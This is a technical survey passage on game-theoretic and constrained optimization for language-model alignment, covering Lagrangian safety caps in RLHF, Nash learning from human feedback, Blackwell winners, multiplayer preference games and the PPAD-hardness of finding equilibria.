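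*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) proves that gradient descent-ascent on its own finds an approximate stationary point of Φ if the second player takes much larger steps than the first. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations, while methods with nested loops need 1/ε³. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million evaluations compared with a thousand.

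Faster convergence can be proved when the second player's objective curves downwards. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence under that assumption and test their method on a safety task with a 70-million-parameter language model. The Lagrangian in that test is linear in the multiplier λ, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Subtracting a small multiple of λ² would add the curvature, but the solution would then slightly exceed the cap whenever the cap was binding.

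None of these results guarantees that the trained model meets the cap. A local solution can exceed the cap at a point where no small change to the model lowers Φ. Deciding whether any setting of the weights meets the cap means deciding whether the global minimum of the cost is at or below it, which is NP-hard for non-convex functions in general.

### Solving for the policy directly

The problem becomes much easier if training can choose the response probabilities directly instead of acting through network weights. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from the new policy π. For a single prompt, with reward r, cost c and cap τ, the problem is

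$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \tau.$$

Average reward and average cost are linear in the probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex, so the whole problem is convex. For a fixed multiplier it also has a closed-form solution:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z_\lambda}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda c(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

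where Z_λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the Lagrangian, which becomes β ln Z_λ + λτ − β KL(π‖π_λ). Only the last term depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π = π_λ.

That leaves one unknown, the multiplier. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the right multiplier minimises a convex function, which here is

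$$D(\lambda) = \lambda\tau + \beta \ln Z_\lambda, \qquad D'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c].$$

The expected cost never rises as λ increases, so it is enough to raise λ from zero until the cost meets the cap.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability. The risky one has reward 1 and cost 1, the harmless one has reward 0 and cost 0, and β = 1. The probability of the risky response is then

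$$p = \frac{e^{1-\lambda}}{1+e^{1-\lambda}}.$$

Without a penalty, p is about 0.73. A cap of 0.5 gives λ = 1, where the penalty exactly cancels the reward and the optimal policy is the reference policy. A cap of 0.25 requires e^(1−λ) = 1/3, so λ = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10. A cap of 0.8 has no effect because p is already below it, so λ stays at zero.

A real language model's policy is too large to write down, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. But D can be estimated from samples, and Huang and colleagues illustrate this with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They prove that gradient descent then needs a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ε), provided that some policy satisfies every cap by a margin and the constraints aren't redundant. After finding the multiplier, they train the language model once with λ fixed. This second stage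 is an ordinary RLHF run, so the optimization problem is still non-convex. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* avoids this stage by freezing the model and applying the trade-off as it generates text.

### Caps that no model can meet

In the two-response example, a cap of 0.01 requires a multiplier of about 5.6. A cap of zero requires an infinite multiplier, because the formula gives the risky response a probability above zero for any finite multiplier. If the cap is negative, the problem has no solution, and the multiplier rises for as long as training continues.

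To rule this out, theorems usually assume *Slater's condition*, which requires that some policy stay below every cap by a positive margin. Such a policy also limits how large the multiplier λ needs to be. With one cap, λ is at most the gap between the best attainable objective and that policy's objective, divided by the policy's margin. For the cap of 0.25, always giving the harmless response leaves a margin of 0.25, so the bound is about 5.3, above the true value of 2.10. Liu and colleagues show that, under this condition, restricting the multiplier to a bounded range gives an equivalent problem, as long as the range includes an optimal multiplier.

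Measurement error can also make a cap impossible to meet. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with caps of 10% on harmful assistance and 10% on refusals of legitimate requests. An open language model scored the responses and overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the measured rate could meet the cap only if the true rate were −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, reaching between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model was refusing only about 2% of legitimate requests. This pushed the model away from refusing anything, and harmful responses fell only from 8.9% (without caps) to 7.6%. Correcting the scorer's average reduced them to 4.8%. On an unseen set of image-based attacks, the corrected version cut harmful responses from 28.9% to 12.8%. Refusals of legitimate requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a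 held-out set of 100.

Han also deliberately distorted a second scorer's scores without changing how it ranked responses. When the scores were too high, both multipliers rose to their limit of 10 in all three runs. When the scores were too low, the harm multiplier fell back to zero, and harm was no lower than without a cap. Both end states are fixed points of the multiplier's update, so reaching a fixed point is weak evidence that the model is safe.

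Raising the multiplier λ can also have no effect on training. The training method GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by their spread. On a harmful prompt in Han's setup, a response with harm score p earns 1 − (1+λ)p. A larger λ multiplies the differences and the spread by the same factor, so it cancels out. In Han's runs with this version, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet 10.2% of responses were harmful, against 8.9% without caps. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by standardising each objective separately before weighting it.

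In the convex problem, fixing λ at its final value from the start should lead to the same policy, but Han's results differed. With the second scorer, the harm multiplier peaked at 2.0 and ended near 1.42, and 7.6% of responses were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 did about as well (8.1%), but a fixed weight of 1.42 left harm at 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty. Because the runs lasted only 80 steps, the most likely explanation is that they stopped before reaching a balance and that much of the reduction in harm came from the early period when the multiplier was high.

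### Oscillation and the final model

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it tends to react late. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle in which training penalises too little, then too much, and the policy alternates between breaking the constraint and being too cautious. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy from control engineering that adds terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing.

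*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two responses. The risky one has reward 1, and its probability is capped at 0.3, the same as under the reference policy. The solution is therefore the reference policy, with a multiplier of 1. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both players, the ordinary updates never converge.

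The failure depends on the step size. Linearising the updates near the solution shows that, if both players move at once, the spiral grows by about 2% a step, but it shrinks if the multiplier's step size is below about 0.24. In the game xy, by contrast, no constant step size works. The KL penalty acts like friction, and it damps the spiral only if the multiplier's steps are small enough. A weak KL penalty requires especially small steps because the policy is then very sensitive to λ. At β = 0.05, moving λ from 0.95 to 1.05 in the earlier example with equally likely responses drops the probability of the risky response from 0.73 to 0.27.

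Li and colleagues' remedy is an *optimistic* update, which uses a prediction of where each player is heading. In their experiments, they replace the multiplier's current gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one. They prove that, when the optimization is over policies, the final iterate converges to the exact solution, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a minimum probability for every response. A guarantee for the final iterate is useful because developers deploy the last version of a model. The standard guarantees for ordinary updates on convex-concave problems apply to an average over the run, and Lin and colleagues' guarantee applies to a version drawn at random from the run.

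Li and colleagues prove a weaker result for network weights, which is that the final iterate approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. Its size depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum response probability. That probability is tiny for long texts, so the neighbourhood may be too large for the result to be of much use to a developer.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose step sizes that make ordinary updates unstable. Their multiplier rate was 0.5, at least 12 times what Dai and colleagues had used. The experiment shows that the optimistic version can work with large step sizes, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary run.

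The game can also lack a balance when the policy is set by network weights. Suppose there is no KL penalty, the cap on cost is 0.5, and only two models are available. One always gives a risky response with reward 1 and cost 1, and the other always gives a harmless response with reward and cost 0. The risky model scores higher when the multiplier is below 1, and the harmless one scores higher when it is above 1. At exactly 1 they tie, but neither has a cost of 0.5, so the multiplier will move again. A policy that gave each response half the time would balance the game, but neither model can represent it.

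*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, proves a bound on the gap between the constrained problem and its multiplier version. The gap depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy, and it vanishes if the network can represent every policy exactly. Even with no gap, gradient training could fail to find the weights that go with the right multiplier.

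## Preference games between policies

The multiplier in a safety constraint is a simple opponent, because its best reply is always zero or its upper limit. The game is more complex when both players are policies and each tries to write responses that people prefer to the other's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training a language model towards the balance of this game, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The method, NLHF, compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one separately.

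### Preferences that run in circles

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. So if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, the scores imply that they also tend to prefer A to C.

Groups of people needn't behave this way. Suppose a third of users rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every user is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

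In the extreme case, A beats B with certainty, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any policy that always gives the same response loses every time to some other policy. Let a policy give the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, and count identical responses as a tie, worth one half. The chances that A, B and C beat this policy are

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{b-c}{2}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \tfrac{c-a}{2}, \qquad \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a-b}{2}.$$

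They are all at most one half only if b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b, so all three probabilities must be one third. A mixture of responses can't do better against this policy than the best single response in the mixture, so no other policy beats it either.

Munos and colleagues also show that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the makeup of the population. In their example, three groups of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a reward model scores one response slightly above the others, and a model trained only on that score always gives that response. A small change in the group sizes switches the model to a different response. The equilibrium gives the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, and these shares change smoothly with the group sizes.

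### The game on a finite list of responses

For a fixed prompt, let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. In practice a trained network, the preference model, estimates it. The two probabilities P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. For two policies, the first player's payoff is its average win rate,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y'),$$

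and the second player gets 1 minus this amount. The game is therefore constant-sum, and since each player can secure one half by copying the other, neither can expect more at equilibrium.

The payoff is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. With n possible responses, an equilibrium policy is any set of probabilities satisfying

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ y') \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every } y'.$$

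These are n linear inequalities, so linear programming finds the equilibrium in time polynomial in n. The problem therefore cannot be PPAD-hard unless PPAD = P. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies payoffs obtained by applying another function to P, which usually makes the game asymmetric. Linear programming still works because the payoff stays linear in each policy.

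A language model has far too many possible responses to list, but *mirror descent* keeps the number of rounds manageable. In each round, it multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with the response's chance of beating the current opponent, then rescales. By the standard bound, with n possible responses, after ln(n)/(2ε²) rounds of self-play the average of all the policies so far loses to any given response at most ½ + ε of the time. For the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens and ε = 0.1, that is about 54,000 rounds. But even a single round is hard to carry out exactly, because it changes the probability of every response.

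As with ordinary multiplier updates, the guarantee applies to the average policy, not the latest one. In the three-response circle, each round of plain self-play moves the policy further from giving each response probability one third, just as gradient descent-ascent on xy moves away from the equilibrium at zero. Storing thousands of language models to average them would be expensive.

Munos and colleagues avoid this with a KL penalty towards a reference policy:

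$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty also keeps the policy near responses that the preference model can judge reliably. The game is now strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second, and it has exactly one equilibrium. However, the penalty slightly weakens the guarantee. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 0.1. The equilibrium policy gives A about 88% of the time, and a policy that always gives A beats it 52.4% of the time.

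Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy with the reference policy and then favours responses that beat the blend:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

Each round shrinks the KL distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1 − ηβ and adds an error of at most 2η². With step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the distance after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). For β = 0.1, about 8,000 rounds bring the distance below 0.1, regardless of the number of responses. This bound holds for the latest policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones.

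### Where the guarantee stops

All of this assumes that training can set the response probabilities directly. In the two-response example, A beats B with probability ½ + m. If the players give A with probabilities p and q, the payoff is ½ + m(p − q), which is linear in both. But a network produces p from its weights, for example as p = 1/(1+e^(−θ)). This S-shaped curve bends upwards for negative θ and downwards for positive θ, and the opponent's curve does the same, so the game is neither convex nor concave in the weights.

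This toy game remains easy because raising θ always helps. In a real network, one weight affects many responses to many prompts, and Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues note in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that global convergence cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions. As in the safety game, a balance may not exist. If each available model always gives one response from the circle, every model loses to some other model.

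Bernasconi and Castiglioni list alignment among the applications of min-max problems, but the problems they construct to prove PPAD-hardness aren't preference games. Their proof therefore leaves open whether NLHF is hard when policies are parameterized by network weights.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play by policy gradients converges under two main conditions. The gradient must be large whenever some other policy could beat the current one by a wide margin, and the KL penalty must be strong enough. The penalty must be strong because the opponent changes at every step, so progress against the old opponent may not carry over to the new one. Under these conditions, the gap to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by the network's approximation error. Adding a second penalty that keeps the policy close to a recent copy of itself removes the need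 for a strong KL penalty, but not the condition on the gradient. That condition holds for some simple parameterisations, but it is unclear whether it holds for a large language model.

### What the two-player experiments tested

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the results. The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. A model trained with plain self-play beat the same baseline 48.9% of the time, and one trained only against the starting model beat it 14.8% of the time. The researchers warn against treating these results as a comparison of NLHF and RLHF, because the two used different learned models of preference. The best Nash-MD version also beat each of the 13 other models, so the top model was not part of a preference cycle.

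Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested the practical form of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a method that approximates mirror descent by training on pairs of responses. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses, and GPT-4o added one of its own and scored all six. Training then favoured high-scoring responses over clearly lower-scoring ones. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. DPO, a common non-game method, reached 37.0% when trained on a fixed set of comparisons. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, compared with 7.1% for DPO.

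GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, which probably inflates these gains. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the responses instead, the 8B model kept 62% of its improvement. Mistral's average response grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506. Each result comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues say the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure.

The experiment also provides little evidence about cyclic preferences. GPT-4o gave every response a single score, and training treated the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one, so the pairs for any one prompt could never form a cycle. The gains more likely came from fresh responses and a strong teacher than from solving a game that a reward model can't represent.

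### Several criteria at once

One preference probability doesn't separate helpfulness from safety. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, keep a separate probability for each criterion, so a contest between two policies produces a list of win rates, written **P**(π, π′). The developer chooses a set T of acceptable lists. The *Blackwell winner* is the policy whose list stays closest to T against its worst opponent:

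$$\pi_B \in \arg\min_\pi\ \max_{\pi'}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(\mathbf{P}(\pi, \pi'),\, T\big).$$

With a single criterion and a target of at least one half, this is the NLHF equilibrium without the KL penalty.

Suppose people find a full answer more helpful than a cautious one 90% of the time, and the cautious one safer 90% of the time. The target is a win rate of at least one half on both criteria. A policy that gives the full answer with probability p falls short by 0.4(1 − p) on helpfulness against an opponent that always answers fully, and by 0.4p on safety against one that is always cautious. If distance from the target is measured by the larger shortfall, the Blackwell winner gives each answer half the time and falls short by 0.2. No weighted sum of the criteria singles out this policy, because a weight above one half on helpfulness selects the full answer, a weight below one half selects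 the cautious one, and at exactly one half every policy ties. Bhatia and colleagues prove that Blackwell winners include every solution of a weighted sum, as well as some policies that no weighted sum identifies.

For a finite list of n responses, the Blackwell winner is easy to compute if the target set T is convex and the distance to it can be computed quickly. The win rates against each opponent are linear in π, so their distance to T is a convex function of π. The worst opponent can always be one that gives a single response, so the problem is to minimize the maximum of n convex functions, which is also convex. A target such as "at least 80% on either criterion" isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. As with NLHF, convexity in the probabilities doesn't carry over to network weights.

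The Blackwell winner need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the example, if the opponent gives the full answer with probability q, the larger shortfall is 0.4|p − q|. The first player reduces this shortfall by moving p closer to q, and the opponent increases it by moving q away from p, so at every pair of policies at least one of them can gain by moving. Training both players would therefore not stop at the Blackwell winner, even though it limits the worst-case shortfall.

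Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated driving policies. One policy won on overall preference and under all nine weightings of the criteria they tried. Of 41 people, 66% preferred a Blackwell winner, mostly a random mixture of two policies, to that policy. But 71% preferred the single policy to a Blackwell winner for a different target set. The choice of target matters, and one success in two attempts with 41 people is modest evidence for the method.

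### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train each policy against several opponents, such as earlier versions of itself. Their formal objective compares one response with a whole group, but their update uses the average of the pairwise win rates. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that the NLHF policy is already an equilibrium of this averaged game. If every opponent plays that policy, a player's average win rate equals its win rate against that policy, which no player can raise above one half. Solving the two-player zero-sum game therefore also solves the multiplayer one, as long as all players share the same preferences.

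Cai and Zheng propose a different multiplayer game, for models that offer k responses and let the user choose. An NLHF policy may gain nothing from the extra responses. If 51% of users prefer one response to any alternative, the policy gives that response every time. In the new game, each of k + 1 players tries to write a response that a user prefers to all k of the others. A policy that forms a symmetric equilibrium, sampled k times, wins at least k/(k+1) of the time against any policy that offers one response, which is two thirds for k = 2.

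For k above 1, there is no general guarantee that self-play converges to this equilibrium. But it provably comes within ε of the same win rate after on the order of 1/ε² rounds if the developer keeps all the past policies and picks one at random for each prompt. Cai and Zheng also find a two-player game with the same win rate that is concave in one policy and convex in the other, so there are methods whose latest policy converges. They haven't yet tested any of this on language models.

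The game is no longer zero-sum when players have different preferences, for instance when one judges responses by helpfulness and another by safety. Wu and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for this version, though it is the closest of their versions to balancing multiple objectives.

They tested both versions on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the version with shared preferences won 57.3% of comparisons, against 56.1% for INPO, the best earlier game-based method, and 54.4% for DPO. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, it won 52.3%, against 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO. When each player had a different reward model, the three resulting policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval and between 50.3% and 51.2% on Arena-Hard. Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of an unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate at up to 1.9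 points, so the lead over INPO on that benchmark could be chance, though the lead on Arena-Hard is larger. The three reward models all grade general quality, so the players' aims probably conflicted much less than helpfulness and safety can.

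## Each objective as a separate player

Wu and colleagues gave each policy its own reward model, so the game was no longer zero-sum and they could no longer guarantee convergence. Their version is a mild case of the most literal kind of balance between objectives, in which each objective has its own parameters. An example is the network that drafts responses for helpfulness and the one that edits them for safety. Finding this kind of balance is PPAD-hard in general, even if each loss is convex in its own parameters, and the proof takes a few lines.

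### The imitation game

Take any continuous map F from the cube [0,1]ⁿ to itself. Player 1 chooses a point x in the cube, player 2 chooses a point y, and they try to lower the losses

$$\ell_1(x,y) = \|x - F(y)\|^2, \qquad \ell_2(x,y) = \|y - x\|^2.$$

Whatever y is, player 1's best choice is x = F(y), which brings its loss to zero. Player 2's best choice is to copy player 1 by setting y = x. At an equilibrium both hold, so x = F(x). Conversely, if both players choose the same fixed point of F, neither can improve. A fast method for balancing two objectives would therefore also find Brouwer fixed points quickly, and finding them is a PPAD-complete problem.

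The argument also holds when the equilibrium is only approximate. If neither player can lower its loss by more than ε, both losses are at most ε, because each player could bring its own loss to zero. Then x is within √ε of F(y) and y is within √ε of x, so y is within 2√ε of F(y). With ε = 0.0001, that distance is at most 0.02.

Each loss is convex in its own player's variable, so if the other player's variable were fixed, gradient descent would lead directly to the minimum. The difficulty comes from the coupling between the players, which the symmetry test detects. With one parameter per player, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −2F′(y) and −2, so the game has a potential, even a weighted one, only if F is a straight line with positive slope.

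According to Bernasconi and Castiglioni, the recent hardness proofs for Nash equilibria rely on imitation, where one player tries to match the other. Imitation needs two different losses, because if the losses were exact opposites, the player being imitated would have a reason to move away.

### Minimising the sum instead

A developer could add the two losses and lower the sum by adjusting x and y together. This is ordinary descent on a single function, so it reaches an approximate stationary point quickly. The sum is zero exactly when x = y and y is a fixed point of F, so a global minimum would be a balance, but descent can stop at a point that is not a global minimum.

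For example, let

$$F(y) = 0.5 - 3.8y + 9y^2 - 5y^3.$$

This F maps the interval [0,1] into itself and has one fixed point, near 0.136. For a given y, the sum is smallest when x is halfway between y and F(y), where it equals (y − F(y))²/2. Descent on the sum therefore moves toward a smaller gap between y and F(y). At y = 0.8 the gap is 0.14, since F(0.8) = 0.66, and the slope of F is exactly 1. A small change in y changes F(y) by the same amount to first order, so the gap barely changes. The point x = 0.73, y = 0.8 is a local minimum of the sum, with a value of 0.0098.

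Neither player would stay there. Player 1 could cut its loss from 0.0049 to zero by moving to 0.66, and player 2 could do the same by moving to 0.73. Minimizing the sum keeps them there because a small step that lowers one player's loss raises the other's equally. A player may keep a loss at a minimum of the sum because reducing it would raise the other's loss by more, whereas at an equilibrium each player ignores how its move would affect the other's loss.

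If both players now take small steps down their own slopes, they leave this point and settle at 0.136. Playing the game works better than lowering the sum here because the example is tiny, and bisection would find the fixed point too. With many parameters, the players' steps may never settle, and no fast method works for every F unless PPAD = P. Descent on the sum stays fast with any number of parameters, but it doesn't solve the original problem.

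### Finite games and concave games

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns finite games, in which each player assigns probabilities to a list of options and a table gives the payoffs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium, but his proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and gives no fast way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2005) that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. They encoded a hard Brouwer map in a game with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others, and then converted it into a four-player game.

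Two teams soon extended the result to three players. A little later, Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players, if their payoffs can be any two tables. There had been some reason to hope that the two-player case was easier, since two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, while three-player games may not. Linear programming does find an equilibrium when the two players' payoffs are exact opposites, as in the preference games between policies.

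Concave games are closer to machine learning, because each player chooses a point in a continuous range. Each player's payoff is concave in that player's own choice, and J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that these games always have an equilibrium. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, show that finding one is PPAD-complete. Their hard case is the imitation game, with two players and payoffs of 2 minus the losses above. Each coordinate of their map is either the constant 1 or the difference between two other coordinates, cut off at 0. They replace the cut-off with a polynomial of fixed degree, so the payoffs are short, explicit formulas. The problem stays hard even at a tolerance that stays fixed as the game grows.

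With one player, maximising a concave function is among the easiest problems in optimisation, so the hardness comes entirely from adding a second. A neural network's loss isn't convex even in the network's own parameters, so the usual goal is only a point where no player can gain to first order. Finding such a point is at least as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a concave game, because in such a game every point of this kind is a Nash equilibrium.

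Developers also want a balance that training would return to after a small disturbance. Every equilibrium of a typical two-player finite game has an *index* of either +1 or −1, and the indices add up to +1. For a broad class of learning rules, only an isolated equilibrium with index +1 can attract all nearby play, though not every such equilibrium does. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is as hard as a stricter version of End-of-the-Line, in which only the end of a path counts as an answer. In the earlier example with eight vertices, 8 and 3 would still be correct, but not 7. The stricter problem is at least as hard as the original, and nobody knows whether it is strictly harder.

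### What learning rules can achieve

These theorems imply that if some efficient learning rule always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, a computer could simulate it to solve every PPAD problem efficiently. In an overview with the same title, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou present their result as evidence that convergence takes prohibitively long in some games. The result doesn't rule out a learning rule that converges slowly in every game, or one that converges quickly in the games that matter.

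Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, looked for a better rule by splitting the Jacobian J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. If A is zero everywhere, the game has a potential, and simultaneous gradient steps descend it. If S is zero everywhere, as in the game xy, infinitely small steps keep the length of the update field ξ constant and the players circle. Such games are easy too, because gradient descent on ½‖ξ‖² reaches a local Nash equilibrium, provided that J is invertible and ½‖ξ‖² grows without limit far from the origin. Most games mix the two types. For these, Balduzzi and colleagues propose *symplectic gradient adjustment*, which replaces ξ with

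$$\xi + \lambda A^{\top}\xi.$$

In the game xy, ξ is (y, −x) and the added term is λ(x, y), so a step against the added term leads directly toward the origin. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step of the method multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 0.82. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.00005 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times under plain descent-ascent. The method also converged quickly on a small generative adversarial network on which plain gradient steps failed completely.

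Descent on ½‖ξ‖² can be tried in any game, and it leads to points where ξ is zero if J is always invertible, though those points may be unstable. The imitation game can fail this condition. With one parameter per player, the determinant of J is 4(1 − F′(y)), which is zero where F has slope 1. Descent on the sum of the two losses got stuck there, and descent on ½‖ξ‖² can get stuck there too, because ½‖ξ‖² is exactly twice that sum.

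Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that no rule can be made to work for every game with separate parameters. He asks for very little. A "reasonable" algorithm stops only where ξ is zero, and from almost every starting point it avoids *strict maxima*, where every player sits on a peak of its own loss. His counterexample has one parameter per player:

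$$L^1 = \tfrac{x^6}{6} - \tfrac{x^2}{2} + xy + g, \qquad L^2 = \tfrac{y^6}{6} - \tfrac{y^2}{2} - xy - g,$$

$$g = \tfrac14\left(\frac{y^4}{1+x^2} - \frac{x^4}{1+y^2}\right).$$

Both losses grow without limit as the parameters do, which would guarantee a minimum if there were only one loss. But here ξ is zero only at the origin, where the terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put each player at a local maximum of its own loss. A reasonable algorithm must therefore either keep moving forever or diverge to infinite loss. Letcher ran existing methods, including symplectic gradient adjustment, 1,000 times with small steps, and every run cycled.

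Adding a proper minimum doesn't help much. Letcher shows that the minimum's basin of attraction can be so small that a reasonable algorithm misses it with probability as close to 1 as desired. He also constructs a zero-sum game in which extrapolation, optimistic updates and several other methods almost never converge when their steps are small.

This obstacle is different from PPAD-hardness. Letcher's first game has only two parameters, and it is easy to check that the slopes vanish at the origin, but the game has no balance worth finding. Keeping both parameters between −2 and 2 would restore Brouwer's guarantee of a fixed point, though that point would be the origin. Letcher leaves open whether large practical systems, such as generative adversarial networks, behave like this.

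Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but no continuous, deterministic rule that computes the players' next probabilities from their current ones can draw all play to equilibrium in every game without cycling anywhere else. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for rules that use all the payoffs and serve no player's interests. The proof uses a game with three options per player whose equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule drew all play to this loop, without cycling anywhere else, topology would require the loop and the space of all probabilities to have the same holes. Only the loop has a hole, so no such rule exists. The journal version is *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023).

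The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that it depends on an atypical game and a demanding definition of convergence. In every game, a trivial rule that knows an equilibrium in advance can reach it by moving straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues extend their result to approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 0.09 on payoffs between 0 and 1, for a set of games with positive volume. But this version requires the rule's recurrent points to be exactly the approximate equilibria, a much stronger condition than requiring play to end at one of them.

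The problem with the trivial rule is computing its first step. Biggar and colleagues show that, given a line through the space of probabilities, a fast method can find any equilibrium on it. One step of the rule reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, so if that step were easy to compute, an equilibrium would be too, and PPAD would equal P. They also consider rules that come with a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that changes in the same direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If both the rule and the function were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem as well as a fixed-point problem, and PPAD would equal CLS.

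Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless PPAD = P, no rule with easily computed steps converges in every game, even if it is allowed exponentially many steps. The conjecture remains open, and they argue that it will be difficult to prove because a convergent rule could begin with tiny steps in a direction that is already easy to compute. Watching the rule for a polynomial number of steps might therefore reveal nothing about where it will end.

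The impossibility theorem covers only deterministic rules, and Milionis and colleagues note that a known random rule almost surely reaches approximate equilibria. *Pure* equilibria, in which nobody randomises, can be even easier to reach. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when there are enough players relative to the number of options each has, a simple rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. The theorem is about games drawn at random, which training objectives are not, but it shows that typical games can be much easier than the worst case.

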